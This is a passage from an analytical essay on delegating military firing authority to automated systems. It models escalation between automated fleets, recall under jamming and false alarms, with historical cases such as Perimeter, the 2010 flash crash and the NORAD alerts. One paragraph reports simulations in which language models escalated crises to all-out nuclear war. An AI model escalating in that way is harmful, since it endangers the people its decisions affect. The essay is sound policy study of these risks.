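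Arkhipov objected to this account. According to the National Security Archive, he complained in a 1997 talk, his only known public statement on the matter, of a plot to "denigrate and defame" Soviet military leaders. The Archive adds that the Russian documents on the deployment are still classified. It is unclear whether Savitsky needed Arkhipov's consent. The National Interest's *Exposed*, a popular retelling, says that two other officers' approval would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he was the brigade's chief of staff and happened to be on board.

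Even if Orlov was wrong about the order, the pursuit, the torpedo and the loss of contact show the problem. Moscow had given the crew the ability to fire, so its control depended on the officers' discipline. Requiring several officers to agree can reduce the risk. With the values used above, the chance that two independent officers both wrongly choose to fire is 0.001², or one in a million. But if an attack has a 30 per cent chance of disabling each officer, the chance that at least one is unavailable, so the required agreement is impossible, is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. The officers on B-59 were also not independent, since they were in the same hot submarine and heard the same explosions.

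### Perimeter

The Soviet Union took another approach to the risk of losing its leaders. It designed Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation after a strike on Moscow. By the usual account, Soviet leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the general staff, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles.

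It is well established that the Soviet Union built such a system. Accounts conflict on whether it could launch without the duty officers, and little is publicly known about its current condition. Most of the detail comes from former Soviet officers, so the popular picture of a fully automatic doomsday machine is doubtful. Feaver says that every generation of strategic leaders has considered it foolhardy to remove people from the launch sequence altogether. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US officials, nevertheless claims that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

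Perimeter could have made a crisis safer in one respect, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But it would be dangerous if the system treated a broken link as proof that the government had been destroyed. Suppose A tells its vessels to fire freely whenever headquarters has been silent for ten minutes. If B's jamming cuts each vessel's link with probability 0.3, about 30 of A's 100 vessels will consider themselves free to fire while headquarters is undamaged. Perimeter reportedly had to detect explosions as well as silence, which guards against this mistake, but a small naval clash may not produce an equally clear sign that headquarters has been lost.

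### Perrow's dilemma and the aircraft carrier

Predelegation and Perimeter are both attempts to combine central control with local action. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems cannot combine them safely. He classified systems by how their parts interact and how quickly trouble spreads. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot immediately see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the one before, with little room to pause or find a substitute.

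Complex systems need local discretion because the people nearest to an unexpected fault have to investigate it and improvise. In tightly coupled systems there is no time to investigate, so everyone has to carry out prescribed steps immediately, under central control. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs operators to improvise and obey at the same time, which Perrow thought no organisation could manage. He considered nuclear power and nuclear weapons to be systems of this kind and argued for abandoning both.

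Two automated fleets in the strait would probably belong there too. A's rules for its vessels will interact with rules that B has kept secret, so neither side can predict the combined behaviour. A missile that arrives within a minute leaves no slack. Tighter control from headquarters may not help, because of what Feaver calls the "paradox of control". The more that senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason they give them to find workarounds, which the commanders may not know about or understand. For instance, a crew that finds the approval procedure too slow might start approving targets in batches.

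Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents, argue that Perrow was too pessimistic. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers. A carrier deck is crowded, fast-moving and full of fuel and explosives, so it is complex and tightly coupled. The crews kept a formal hierarchy, but when the pace rose, decisions moved to whoever had the relevant expertise, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend landings on seeing a hazard, without asking a superior. Several people watched the same operation, and the crew trained constantly.

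The carrier shows that a skilled organisation can alternate between obedience and discretion, but it is doubtful that this carries over to a crisis. A carrier crew launches and lands aircraft daily and learns from small errors, while a clash between two automated fleets would be rare, and A can rehearse only its own side of it. An adversary might also try to deceive A, a problem carrier crews rarely face during landings. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and found near-accidents that supported Perrow more than the optimists.

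On the carrier, many more people have the authority to stop an operation than to start one, and this feature could still be useful. If five independent observers each have an even chance of noticing a mistaken target, and any of them can halt the attack, the chance that it goes ahead is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. An unnecessary halt on a carrier usually means that a pilot has to try the landing again. Wide authority to stop suits attack better than defence, because halting an attack on a harmless ship does similarly little damage, whereas A could lose the vessel if someone halts its defence against an incoming missile.

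### Headquarters or the front

AI strengthens the case both for centralising authority and for delegating it. Software can combine sensor data from an entire theatre and propose a plan to one commander. Similar software on a smaller computer can let a junior officer plan an operation that used to require a large staff. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* sets out this debate through interviews with military and technical experts.

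Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, argues that large headquarters no longer survive. He says a command post with its vehicles, tents and antennas lasts only minutes on the Russian-Ukrainian front. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, makes a similar point about Western air forces, which process most information in a few large operations centres. He expects better computing to move the processing and many important decisions towards the front. He suggests that a small forward post could use AI to coordinate complex operations without becoming a large target.

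Neither Kott nor Kaushal rejects central control altogether. Kott says the balance is "always a mix". Two soldiers with a drone can now do a great deal of damage without help, but when missiles and cyber attacks launched thousands of miles apart must reach one target at the same time, someone at a higher level has to coordinate them. Kaushal accepts that a theatre commander who receives all the data can be very effective when everything works, but he doubts that it will against an enemy trying to break the system.

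China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have a doctrine called "systems destruction warfare", under which they would use missiles, jamming and cyber attacks against the headquarters and links that hold an opponent's forces together. Even a well-protected headquarters is vulnerable, because it has to communicate with ships and aircraft that are not well protected. Dean Cheng, a specialist on China, adds that an attacker can alter messages. If every third message is false, commanders may stop trusting the rest.

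The PLA faces the same problem. Some Chinese military writers want to delegate authority to the lowest levels, and the analyst Kevin Pollpeter says they often picture AI as a chief of staff that offers options to a human commander. But the PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and Pollpeter thinks the role of its political commissars has, if anything, grown under Xi Jinping. In its own assessments, the PLA also complains that junior officers cope badly with uncertainty. Breaking Defense concludes that China's leaders will be reluctant to delegate and that Western forces can exploit this. The experts it quotes are more cautious. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND says it is too early to tell whether the reformers have any influence, and Cheng warns against assuming that authoritarian states cannot innovate.

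This debate is mostly about winning battles, but what helps win a battle can make a crisis worse. If American planners can paralyse China's forces by striking a few command centres, they gain an advantage in war, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to act before the strike or to hand authority to officers they do not trust. The same applies to China's plans against American operations centres.

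In the strait, A could reduce this pressure by replacing its one headquarters with five small posts, each with complete information about the situation and software to plan for the whole fleet. Any post could order an attack, and the vessels could not attack without such an order. In the model above, this gives A almost all the protection against a first strike with only a small increase in wrongful use. The posts would have to agree on which of them is in command at any moment, or two of them might send conflicting orders.

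### Agent Network

The most prominent American project in this area keeps formal authority with commanders. On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents for targeting and battle management (MeriTalk, *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*). According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". The network will not select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders will "remain in charge of every decision". The project involves Palantir, whose software underlies the department's existing Maven targeting system, and a smaller company, Lumbra. The regional commands for the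 Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners.

Agent Network does not formally change how many people can order an attack, but it does change the options they choose from. If agents review thousands of reports and present three possible targets, the software has done most of the selection before the commander makes the final choice. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

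The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) objects that current methods may be unable to support that promise. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, for instance that the system in service is the same as the one tested. Agents weaken all eight. An agent that stores memories changes from week to week, and it may bring in subagents that did not exist when testers certified it. When agents delegate to other agents, errors affect the commander's picture of the situation sooner, so people have less opportunity to intervene.

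Eisenhower could try to prevent sub-delegation by limiting who read his instructions. A commander whose AI agents pass work to other agents may not know how many are involved. None of these agents can order a strike, so the risk of wrongful use does not grow directly with their number, as it does with the number of armed vessels. But each agent could introduce an error into the options the commander sees. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission. They also think some testing has to continue after the system enters service.

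According to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

Delegation to machines may go furthest in cyber defence, where an attack can do its damage before an officer reads the first alert. Feaver and Geers argue that some automated response is inevitable there and that governments can delegate it fairly easily if it is purely defensive. A program can block malicious code without identifying its sender. Counterattacking requires identifying the attacker, and the trail often ends at a hacked computer in a country that will not help investigators. The same distinction between defence and attack applies to predelegation and split authority, and it is easier to apply inside one's own network than at sea.

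MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, said on 12 October 2026 that his staff were deciding which tasks AI agents could do alone. A human currently checks all the agents' work, and the command plans to give them more autonomy as they prove reliable. Some of the agents support offensive operations, for which Feaver and Geers think the case for delegation is much weaker.

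### Recalling 100 vessels

Whoever delegates authority may later need to take it back. Suppose A has told its 100 vessels to fire by rule and then agrees to a ceasefire. B's jamming blocks each link with probability 0.3, independently of the others. On average, 30 vessels would miss a single recall order, and the chance that it reaches all 100 is 0.7^100, or about 3 in 10 quadrillion.

Repeating the order helps a great deal if the jamming is intermittent, so that each attempt has an independent 70 per cent chance of getting through.

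| Attempts | Average number of vessels not reached | Chance of reaching all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | effectively zero |
| 4 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 6 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 8 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

At one attempt a minute, A could be fairly confident after eight minutes. But if B jams the same 30 links continuously, the eighth attempt reaches no more vessels than the first. Vessels could also relay the order to each other. A vessel that has six neighbours with the order misses it only if its direct link and all six neighbour links fail, which has a probability of 0.3⁷, or about 0.02 per cent. For a vessel at a corner of the formation with two neighbours, the probability is 2.7 per cent. A powerful jammer that covers a whole area could still cut off a group of vessels.

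A also needs to know whether the order has worked. If each acknowledgement has the same 70 per cent chance of getting back, headquarters will hear from about 49 vessels after the first attempt. Another 21 will have stopped firing, but A cannot tell them from the 30 that never received the order. At that point, A's leader can safely tell B that 49 vessels are under control, but no more.

A can avoid the need for a recall message by making permission expire. Suppose headquarters renews each vessel's permission every ten minutes, and the permission lapses after an hour without renewal. Under intermittent jamming, a vessel would lose permission only if it missed six renewals in a row, which has a probability of about 0.07 per cent. Under continuous jamming, the 30 isolated vessels would stop firing within the hour, so A could promise B a complete ceasefire by a fixed time. Under Eisenhower's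 instructions, by contrast, a commander's authority continued until contact returned.

Expiry lets B disarm A's vessels by jamming them for an hour, and then attack them. A could limit this by combining expiry with split authority, so that an isolated vessel loses its permission to attack but can still defend itself as long as its ammunition lasts.

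## How automated responses can escalate a clash

Under intermittent jamming, A needs about eight minutes to be fairly sure that a recall has reached all 100 of its vessels. If both fleets follow automated firing rules, they could exchange hundreds of shots in that time. The number depends on how strongly each side's software reacts to what the other side has just done.

### A loop that nobody designed

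Suppose one of A's vessels fires a burst across the bow of one of B's. B's sensors detect the burst, and B's software has to classify it as a warning, an accident or an attack. One of B's vessels then carries out the response that B's rules assign to that class. A's sensors detect that response, and A's software goes through the same steps. Each side's engineers tested their own half of this loop, but nobody has tested the two halves together.

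The simplest model includes only the size of each response. Side A answers each of side B's acts with *a* times as much force, and B answers each of A's with *b* times as much. One reply from each side therefore multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. The clash dies out if that product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

The violence can grow even if neither side wants it to. Suppose both sides intend to retaliate exactly in kind, but each side's sensors overestimate incoming fire by 20 per cent. Then *a* = *b* = 1.2 and the product is 1.44. If each reply takes two seconds, there are 15 replies in 30 seconds, and the last is about 15 times (1.2¹⁵) as large as the first act. If the first act was one missile and each fleet carries 400, B fires its last missile after 54 seconds.

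If an officer on each side spends ten minutes reviewing every reply, the same 15 replies take two and a half hours, and B runs out of missiles after four and a half hours. The delay gives leaders time to telephone each other but does not change the product. If the officers approve everything, the fleets still fire as many missiles as they would without review. If B's officers halve each reply, *b* falls to 0.6, the product falls to 0.72 and the clash dies out.

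A can also stop the growth alone by keeping *a* below about 0.83, if *b* stays at 1.2. But staying just under that limit helps little. With *a* = 0.8, the violence shrinks by only 4 per cent per round, and the two sides together use 55 times the force of the first act before the clash ends. With *a* = 0.5, they use 5.5 times that force. Either way, A takes more fire than it returns, which a government may find hard to defend at home. A also has to guess *b*, because B keeps its rules secret.

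The history of war gives some support to the idea of multiplication. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) simulates conflicts by giving each one a duration and an initial severity, then changing the severity each year using escalation factors taken from real wars. The simulated civil wars closely matched the sizes of real ones between 1946 and 2008. Without the escalation factors, they tended to be too small for their length. The factors measure yearly changes in wars run by people, so they are little help in estimating *a* and *b* for two automated fleets.

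### When one shot draws many replies

The reaction model treats each fleet as a single shooter. Under free fire by rule, there are 200 possible shooters in the strait, and one shot may trigger several more. Suppose *m* nearby vessels detect each shot, and each fires in response with probability *p*. Each shot then causes an average of *R* = *m* × *p* more. If *R* is below 1, the whole chain averages 1 ÷ (1 − *R*) shots, including the first.

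With five neighbours and *p* = 0.15, *R* is 0.75 and the average chain has four shots. In 44 per cent of cases (0.85⁵), the first shot draws no reply. If *p* rises to 0.25, *R* is 1.25, and the chain can keep growing until the vessels run out of ammunition or targets.

Even then, about 55 per cent of chains in a large fleet die out by chance, so the danger is hard to find in exercises. A navy with these rules that held three trials would have about a 17 per cent chance of seeing nothing worse than a few shots each time.

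Better sensors and links can push *R* above 1 without any change to the firing rules. Suppose A centralises its data, so that all 100 vessels see every shot by B, but leaves each vessel the authority to fire. If each still fires with probability 0.15, one shot draws 15 replies on average. To bring that below one, A would have to cut *p* below 1 per cent or let only the vessels closest to the shot reply. Centralising information while leaving authority local may therefore be less stable than centralising both or neither.

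Central assignment limits escalation when headquarters picks at most one vessel to answer each shot. If B does the same, *R* cannot exceed 1. If each headquarters also leaves half the shots unanswered, *R* is 0.5 and the average chain has two shots. The auction described earlier could assign vessels in this way without a headquarters, but if a bid is lost in transmission, two vessels could answer the same shot.

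The same headquarters can make every vessel fire at once if it interprets one shot as the start of a general attack. Suppose it does so 3 per cent of the time and otherwise orders no reply. A single shot by B then leads to an average of three further shots, the same as in the chain with *p* = 0.15, but when a reply comes, it is a salvo of 100 shots. B's leaders could dismiss a scattered exchange of four shots as a mistake by a few vessels, but they would almost certainly read a full salvo as a decision to go to war.

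### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, is a well-documented case from finance of automated systems triggering one another. Staff at two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduced an edited summary of their report.

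Markets were already falling that day on fears about Greek debt. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company's program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

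High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. As a group they rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so they soon began selling too. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. The high-frequency traders were then passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price fell by 1.7 per cent in roughly the same period.

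The reaction model gives a rough idea of why this loop could feed itself. The fund's program sold 0.09 contracts for every contract traded, so *a* was 0.09. The product exceeds 1 if each contract the program sells leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading. That could happen if fast traders resell the same contract repeatedly, but it would be implausible if every buyer kept what it bought.

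*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the E-mini fell by 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. The Dow Jones index was at one point down by nearly 1,000 points. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price rose by 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. The fund's program kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause, while prices were climbing, so its sales cannot explain the crash without the other traders' reactions.

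The pause applied to everyone in the futures market and ended the fall there, but it did not protect individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their own systems to stop when prices moved too far. These separate pauses helped to disrupt the stock market because they came at about the same time and left few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3 pm, traders' programs and customers' orders produced more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level, some at a penny and some at $100,000.

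Military writers sometimes overstate how sudden the crash was and oversimplify its cause. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes a Dow fall of over 9 per cent in five minutes and calls high-frequency algorithms the primary drivers. Preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010) put the Dow 3.91 per cent below the previous day's close at 2:40 and 9.16 per cent below it at the low, so the fall after 2:40 was about five percentage points. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

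### How far the comparison with markets holds

The crash shows that programs which follow ordinary instructions can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted. Trading firms hide their algorithms from competitors, much as A and B would. But the firms share an exchange, accept its rules and cannot trade while it is closed. As the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out, the exchange, not the individual traders, triggers a halt, and combat has no equivalent central body. If A stops firing for five seconds, B may use the time to shoot.

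Another difference is that the exchanges agreed to cancel the most extreme trades after the market closed on 6 May, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. A falling price also eventually attracts buyers who think the shares are cheap, and their buying pushes the price back up. Nothing comparable reliably returns a clash to peace, because losing vessels might make A's leaders either more cautious or angrier.

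Investigators would also have less evidence. The regulators could study trading records from all sides and question the firms, but still needed almost five months to publish their report. After a clash in the strait, A and B would each have half of the record and good reasons not to show it to the other. Their leaders might have to decide within hours what to do next.

People had a chance to step in on 6 May, and many made things worse. Once their systems had paused, staff at trading firms had to judge whether the prices were real. Several firms told regulators they had feared a cataclysmic event that they had not yet heard about, and a significant number left the market altogether. Officers who return to their screens to find 40 missiles in the air could similarly conclude that a war has begun and order the response they had planned for one.

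A naval clash is safer than a market in one respect, because a vessel can fire each missile only once, whereas traders can resell the same contract indefinitely.

### Scharre's argument

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, made the comparison in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and developed it in a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He starts by arguing that, although many senior American officers want to keep people in the loop, a force that waits for human approval may lose to a competitor that does not. He quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions faster.

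Automated missile defences have existed since at least the 1980s, because people cannot react in time to several missiles from different directions. Scharre expects machine control to spread beyond this narrow use over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side are responding to one another along a whole front. People might still set the goals, but they could not intervene moment by moment. An unexpected interaction between the two sides' systems could then escalate before anyone understood it. Some Chinese writers call the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions the "battlefield singularity".

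Scharre also thinks machines handle vague orders badly. A commander in a crisis can tell a crew to defend itself but not start a war, and trust the crew to work out what that means. Scharre is not sure AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he allows that they might. He thinks adding autonomy to something like the Cuban missile crisis would make it more brittle.

This argument rests on two claims, one about how automated forces interact and one about what governments will choose to build. The arithmetic above supports the first, since violence can keep escalating once *a* × *b* or *R* passes 1. But it is no evidence that any navy would give its vessels such rules, and most of Scharre's critics doubt that one would.

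### What the critics say

No flash war has ever occurred. The accidents Scharre mentions from decades of automated missile defence happened in 2003, when American Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft, and none of them set off an exchange of fire. However, he notes that armed forces have not widely used these systems in their automated modes. An escalating loop needs automated fire on both sides, so the absence of a flash war so far is weak evidence that two forces using automated fire could face each other safely.

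Another objection is that armed forces value control. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is mainly about nuclear forces, argues that many warnings assume behaviour at odds with how armed forces and leaders normally act. Officers want weapons that work, and serious safety flaws stop a weapon from working. Leaders also avoid giving up the choice of whether to escalate. This is a good reason to doubt that A would deliberately choose a high *a*. It is less reassuring about mistakes, because A could set a moderate *a*, test it thoroughly and still be wrong about *b*. The article finds no empirical evidence that could settle the matter.

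Physical forces are also slow. A vessel travelling at 30 knots needs about 11 minutes to cover ten kilometres, and a missile flying at 270 metres a second needs 37 seconds. If vessels replied only after a hit, they could sustain a two-second cycle only within about 540 metres of each other. But they could reply as soon as they detected a launch, and dozens of missiles might then be in the air before the first one landed. Supplies set a firmer limit, because two fleets could empty their launchers in a minute but would need days to reload them, move troops and bring up other ships. A flash battle is therefore much easier to imagine than a flash war.

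The last objection is that political leaders decide whether to go to war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders would not hand the most important decision of their lives to an AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also doubts that any senior leader would cede all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. It adds that because wars are rare, software trained on past crises would tend to treat a new one as unlikely to end in war. This could be true of a system that forecasts an opponent's intentions, but not of a vessel programmed to fire when it detects an armed boat within two kilometres, because that rule involves no forecast.

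Leaders can also decide in advance without thinking they are giving anything up. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments program their "red lines" into drones to look tough in negotiations. The scenario is not evidence that anyone would do this, but leaders do sometimes sign conditional orders with consequences they would not want. American presidents approved the Furtherance instructions, which could have sent nuclear weapons against China in response to a Soviet attack.

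### Where the objections are weakest

In missile defence, the need for speed has already outweighed the preference for human control. A ship's crew can switch on an automatic mode in which software detects and shoots down whatever it classifies as a threat. This usually dampens a clash, because intercepting a missile prevents damage and kills nobody. It becomes dangerous when the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, or when authority to intercept and authority to counterattack are not separated, so the same network may also fire at the ship that launched the missile.

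The objection about slow physical forces does not apply to cyber operations, because malicious code has no flight time and, unlike a stock of missiles, does not run out. The design of the response therefore matters more. A program that only blocks an attack has an *a* of zero, while one that counterattacks has a positive *a*. If the counterattack hits a hacked computer in a third country, that country's defences could respond, bringing into the chain a participant that neither side meant to involve.

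Uncrewed vessels in close contact are the hardest case to judge. At a few hundred metres, even replies to actual hits could follow within two seconds. Commanders may also accept looser firing rules when they have no crew to lose, which would raise *p*. But a government can more easily overlook a sunken drone than dead sailors. Uncrewed vessels would probably clash more often than crewed ones, but each clash would be less likely to lead to war.

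A fast battle could also make nuclear forces more dangerous, even if AI has no role in controlling them. A government might fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that this fear could encourage predelegation or launch on warning (firing before an incoming attack lands). But the article adds that nuclear states already plan for sudden conventional defeat, and that those confident that their weapons would survive a first strike have less need for such measures. It suggests that states with more vulnerable arsenals, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, would find automation more tempting.

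### Wargames and simulations

CSIS complained that researchers had explored these risks mostly through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games, so in early 2023 it ran a randomised experiment. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple. Organisers told one group how far Purple had integrated AI into its forces and left the other uncertain. Over three rounds, Purple escalated from pressure to limited strikes on the ally, and then to conventional attacks that also hit Green's early-warning radars.

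In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and in both groups over 60 per cent of players combined different instruments, such as diplomacy and military moves. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But in discussion, players who did not know Purple's capabilities wanted more diplomatic contact to find out what they were, and some players in the other group worried that Purple's automated warning systems might misclassify extra surveillance as preparation for an attack.

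The experiment had only 29 players, so it could have missed any difference that wasn't large. It also varied what people knew about the rival's AI, not how fast either side's machines replied. The players had time to talk, and the organisers had scripted Purple's moves, so Green's actions could not change how strongly Purple responded. The game therefore lacked the feedback that the flash-war argument depends on.

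Simulations between AI systems can restore some of that feedback. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models managed simulated nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games, both times because a built-in accident rule raised its already extreme choices to the maximum. But the games were turn-based, so they tested the models' judgement more than their speed.

In a closer test of the flash-war claim, two teams would write firing rules for A and B without seeing each other's work. The organisers would then run the two sets against each other thousands of times at full speed, first with free fire and then with central assignment, and count how often a single shot emptied the launchers. They would need many runs because a chain with *R* = 1.25 dies out more often than not.

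## False alarms and errors that systems share

A false alarm could trigger the first shot in a clash between automated fleets. The usual protection is duplication, so A fits its vessels with several sensors and programs them to act only when most of the sensors agree. How well this works depends on whether the sensors' errors are independent.

### Voting and common causes

Suppose A watches for incoming missiles with a radar, an infrared camera and a receiver that picks up the missiles' own radar signals. At each check, each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a missile that is not there. If the software acts on any single report, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. If it acts only when at least two sensors report a missile, the chance falls to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent.

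Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's errors come from something that affects all three at once, such as a bad software update. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The three sensors are wrong together in 0.1 per cent of checks. Their remaining errors are independent and add about 0.02 per cent, so the total is about 0.12 per cent, four times the rate for fully independent sensors.

Adding sensors barely helps when some of their errors have a common cause. With five independent sensors and a three-of-five vote, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.001 per cent. If a tenth of the errors have a common cause, the rate stays at about 0.1 per cent, because voting cannot remove an error that all the sensors make. Requiring all the sensors to agree does not remove such errors either, and it makes the system miss more real missiles. If three sensors each independently detect 90 per cent of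 missiles, a two-of-three vote detects 97 per cent but a unanimous vote detects only 73 per cent.

Duplication can also change how people behave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure through three mechanisms. These were common errors, shirking (each guard relies on the others) and overcompensation (managers who feel safer take more risks). Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system as guards were added in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common errors. An officer who knows that three sensors have already voted may likewise check less carefully.

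### The rarity of real attacks

Most alarms would be false even with independent sensors, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose an attack is under way at one in a million checks, and the vote detects 99 per cent of real attacks. A billion checks would include 1,000 attacks. The vote would detect 990 of them and raise about 298,000 false alarms, so only about 0.3 per cent of alarms would be real.

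An attack is more likely during a crisis, so the same alarm is more likely to be right than it would be at other times. The table gives this probability.

| Errors | Attack probability 1 in 1,000,000 | Attack probability 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.3% | 77% |
| A tenth shared | 0.08% | 44% |

In peacetime, leaders should doubt the alarm whether or not the sensors are independent. But in a crisis, leaders who wrongly assume that the sensors are independent will think an attack is probably under way when the odds are slightly against it.

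Officers in the American warning system often had to make such judgements in 1979 and 1980. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, compared infrared signals from satellites with those of known Soviet missiles, but natural phenomena could produce similar signals. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 3,703 routine conferences among duty officers in 18 months. Officers held another 147, about one every four days, to evaluate possible threats to the continent. Four events led to a conference with more senior commanders, and none led to the highest-level conference, which would have included the president.

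This experience gave officers good reason to doubt an alarm, but it could also make them careless. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

### One model on 100 vessels

A headquarters that receives every vessel's data can notice when one radar's readings differ from the rest. But if the error is in the headquarters' own software, it affects the whole fleet at once. Letting each vessel judge for itself avoids this only if the vessels judge differently. A hundred vessels that run the same model, trained on the same data, share that model's errors even though each makes its own decisions.

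Suppose, as before, that each of A's 100 vessels has a one in 10,000 chance per day of firing a mistaken shot. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such shot in a 30-day crisis is about 26 per cent, and there will probably be only one. If every vessel makes the same error at the same time, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent, but all 100 vessels fire. The average number of mistaken shots is 0.3 in both cases. The shared error makes the crisis much harder to control, because B is unlikely to dismiss a full salvo as a mistake. It is also harder to find in trials, because it appears rarely.

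Real fleets would fall between these extremes. Vessels in different places face different scenes, so a flaw in the model would affect only those that encountered its trigger. However, if B discovered the trigger, B could deliberately expose many vessels to it, perhaps to make A look like the aggressor.

A could buy models from several suppliers, but this makes shared errors less likely only if the suppliers also use different training data and different underlying models. Diversity helps most if each vessel carries two models that must agree before it fires. If each model is wrong on one day in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same day once in 100 million days. If they share a tenth of their errors, both are wrong about once in 100,000 days. A would also have to test and maintain two models instead of one.

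People who judge for themselves can protect against false alarms. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one of about 30 centres obeyed. Staff at the others recognised the mistake and departed from the standard procedure. Thirty copies of one program, given the same order, would probably all have obeyed or all have refused.

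### NORAD, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, someone accidentally fed a test scenario into NORAD's computers, and NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet missile attack. So did displays at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the attack therefore did not look like a local glitch. But the agreement between the displays was no evidence that the attack was real, because they all showed data from NORAD's computers.

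*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwards Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of a false warning in which NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from satellites and radars, and within a minute their officers noticed that the radars had detected no missiles. They concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president on board. No nuclear-armed aircraft moved.

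The people making the decision could recognise the false alarm because they also received data directly from the sensors. If the test data had entered through the sensors, these direct feeds would have falsely confirmed the attack. NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure afterwards, but it moved its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress.

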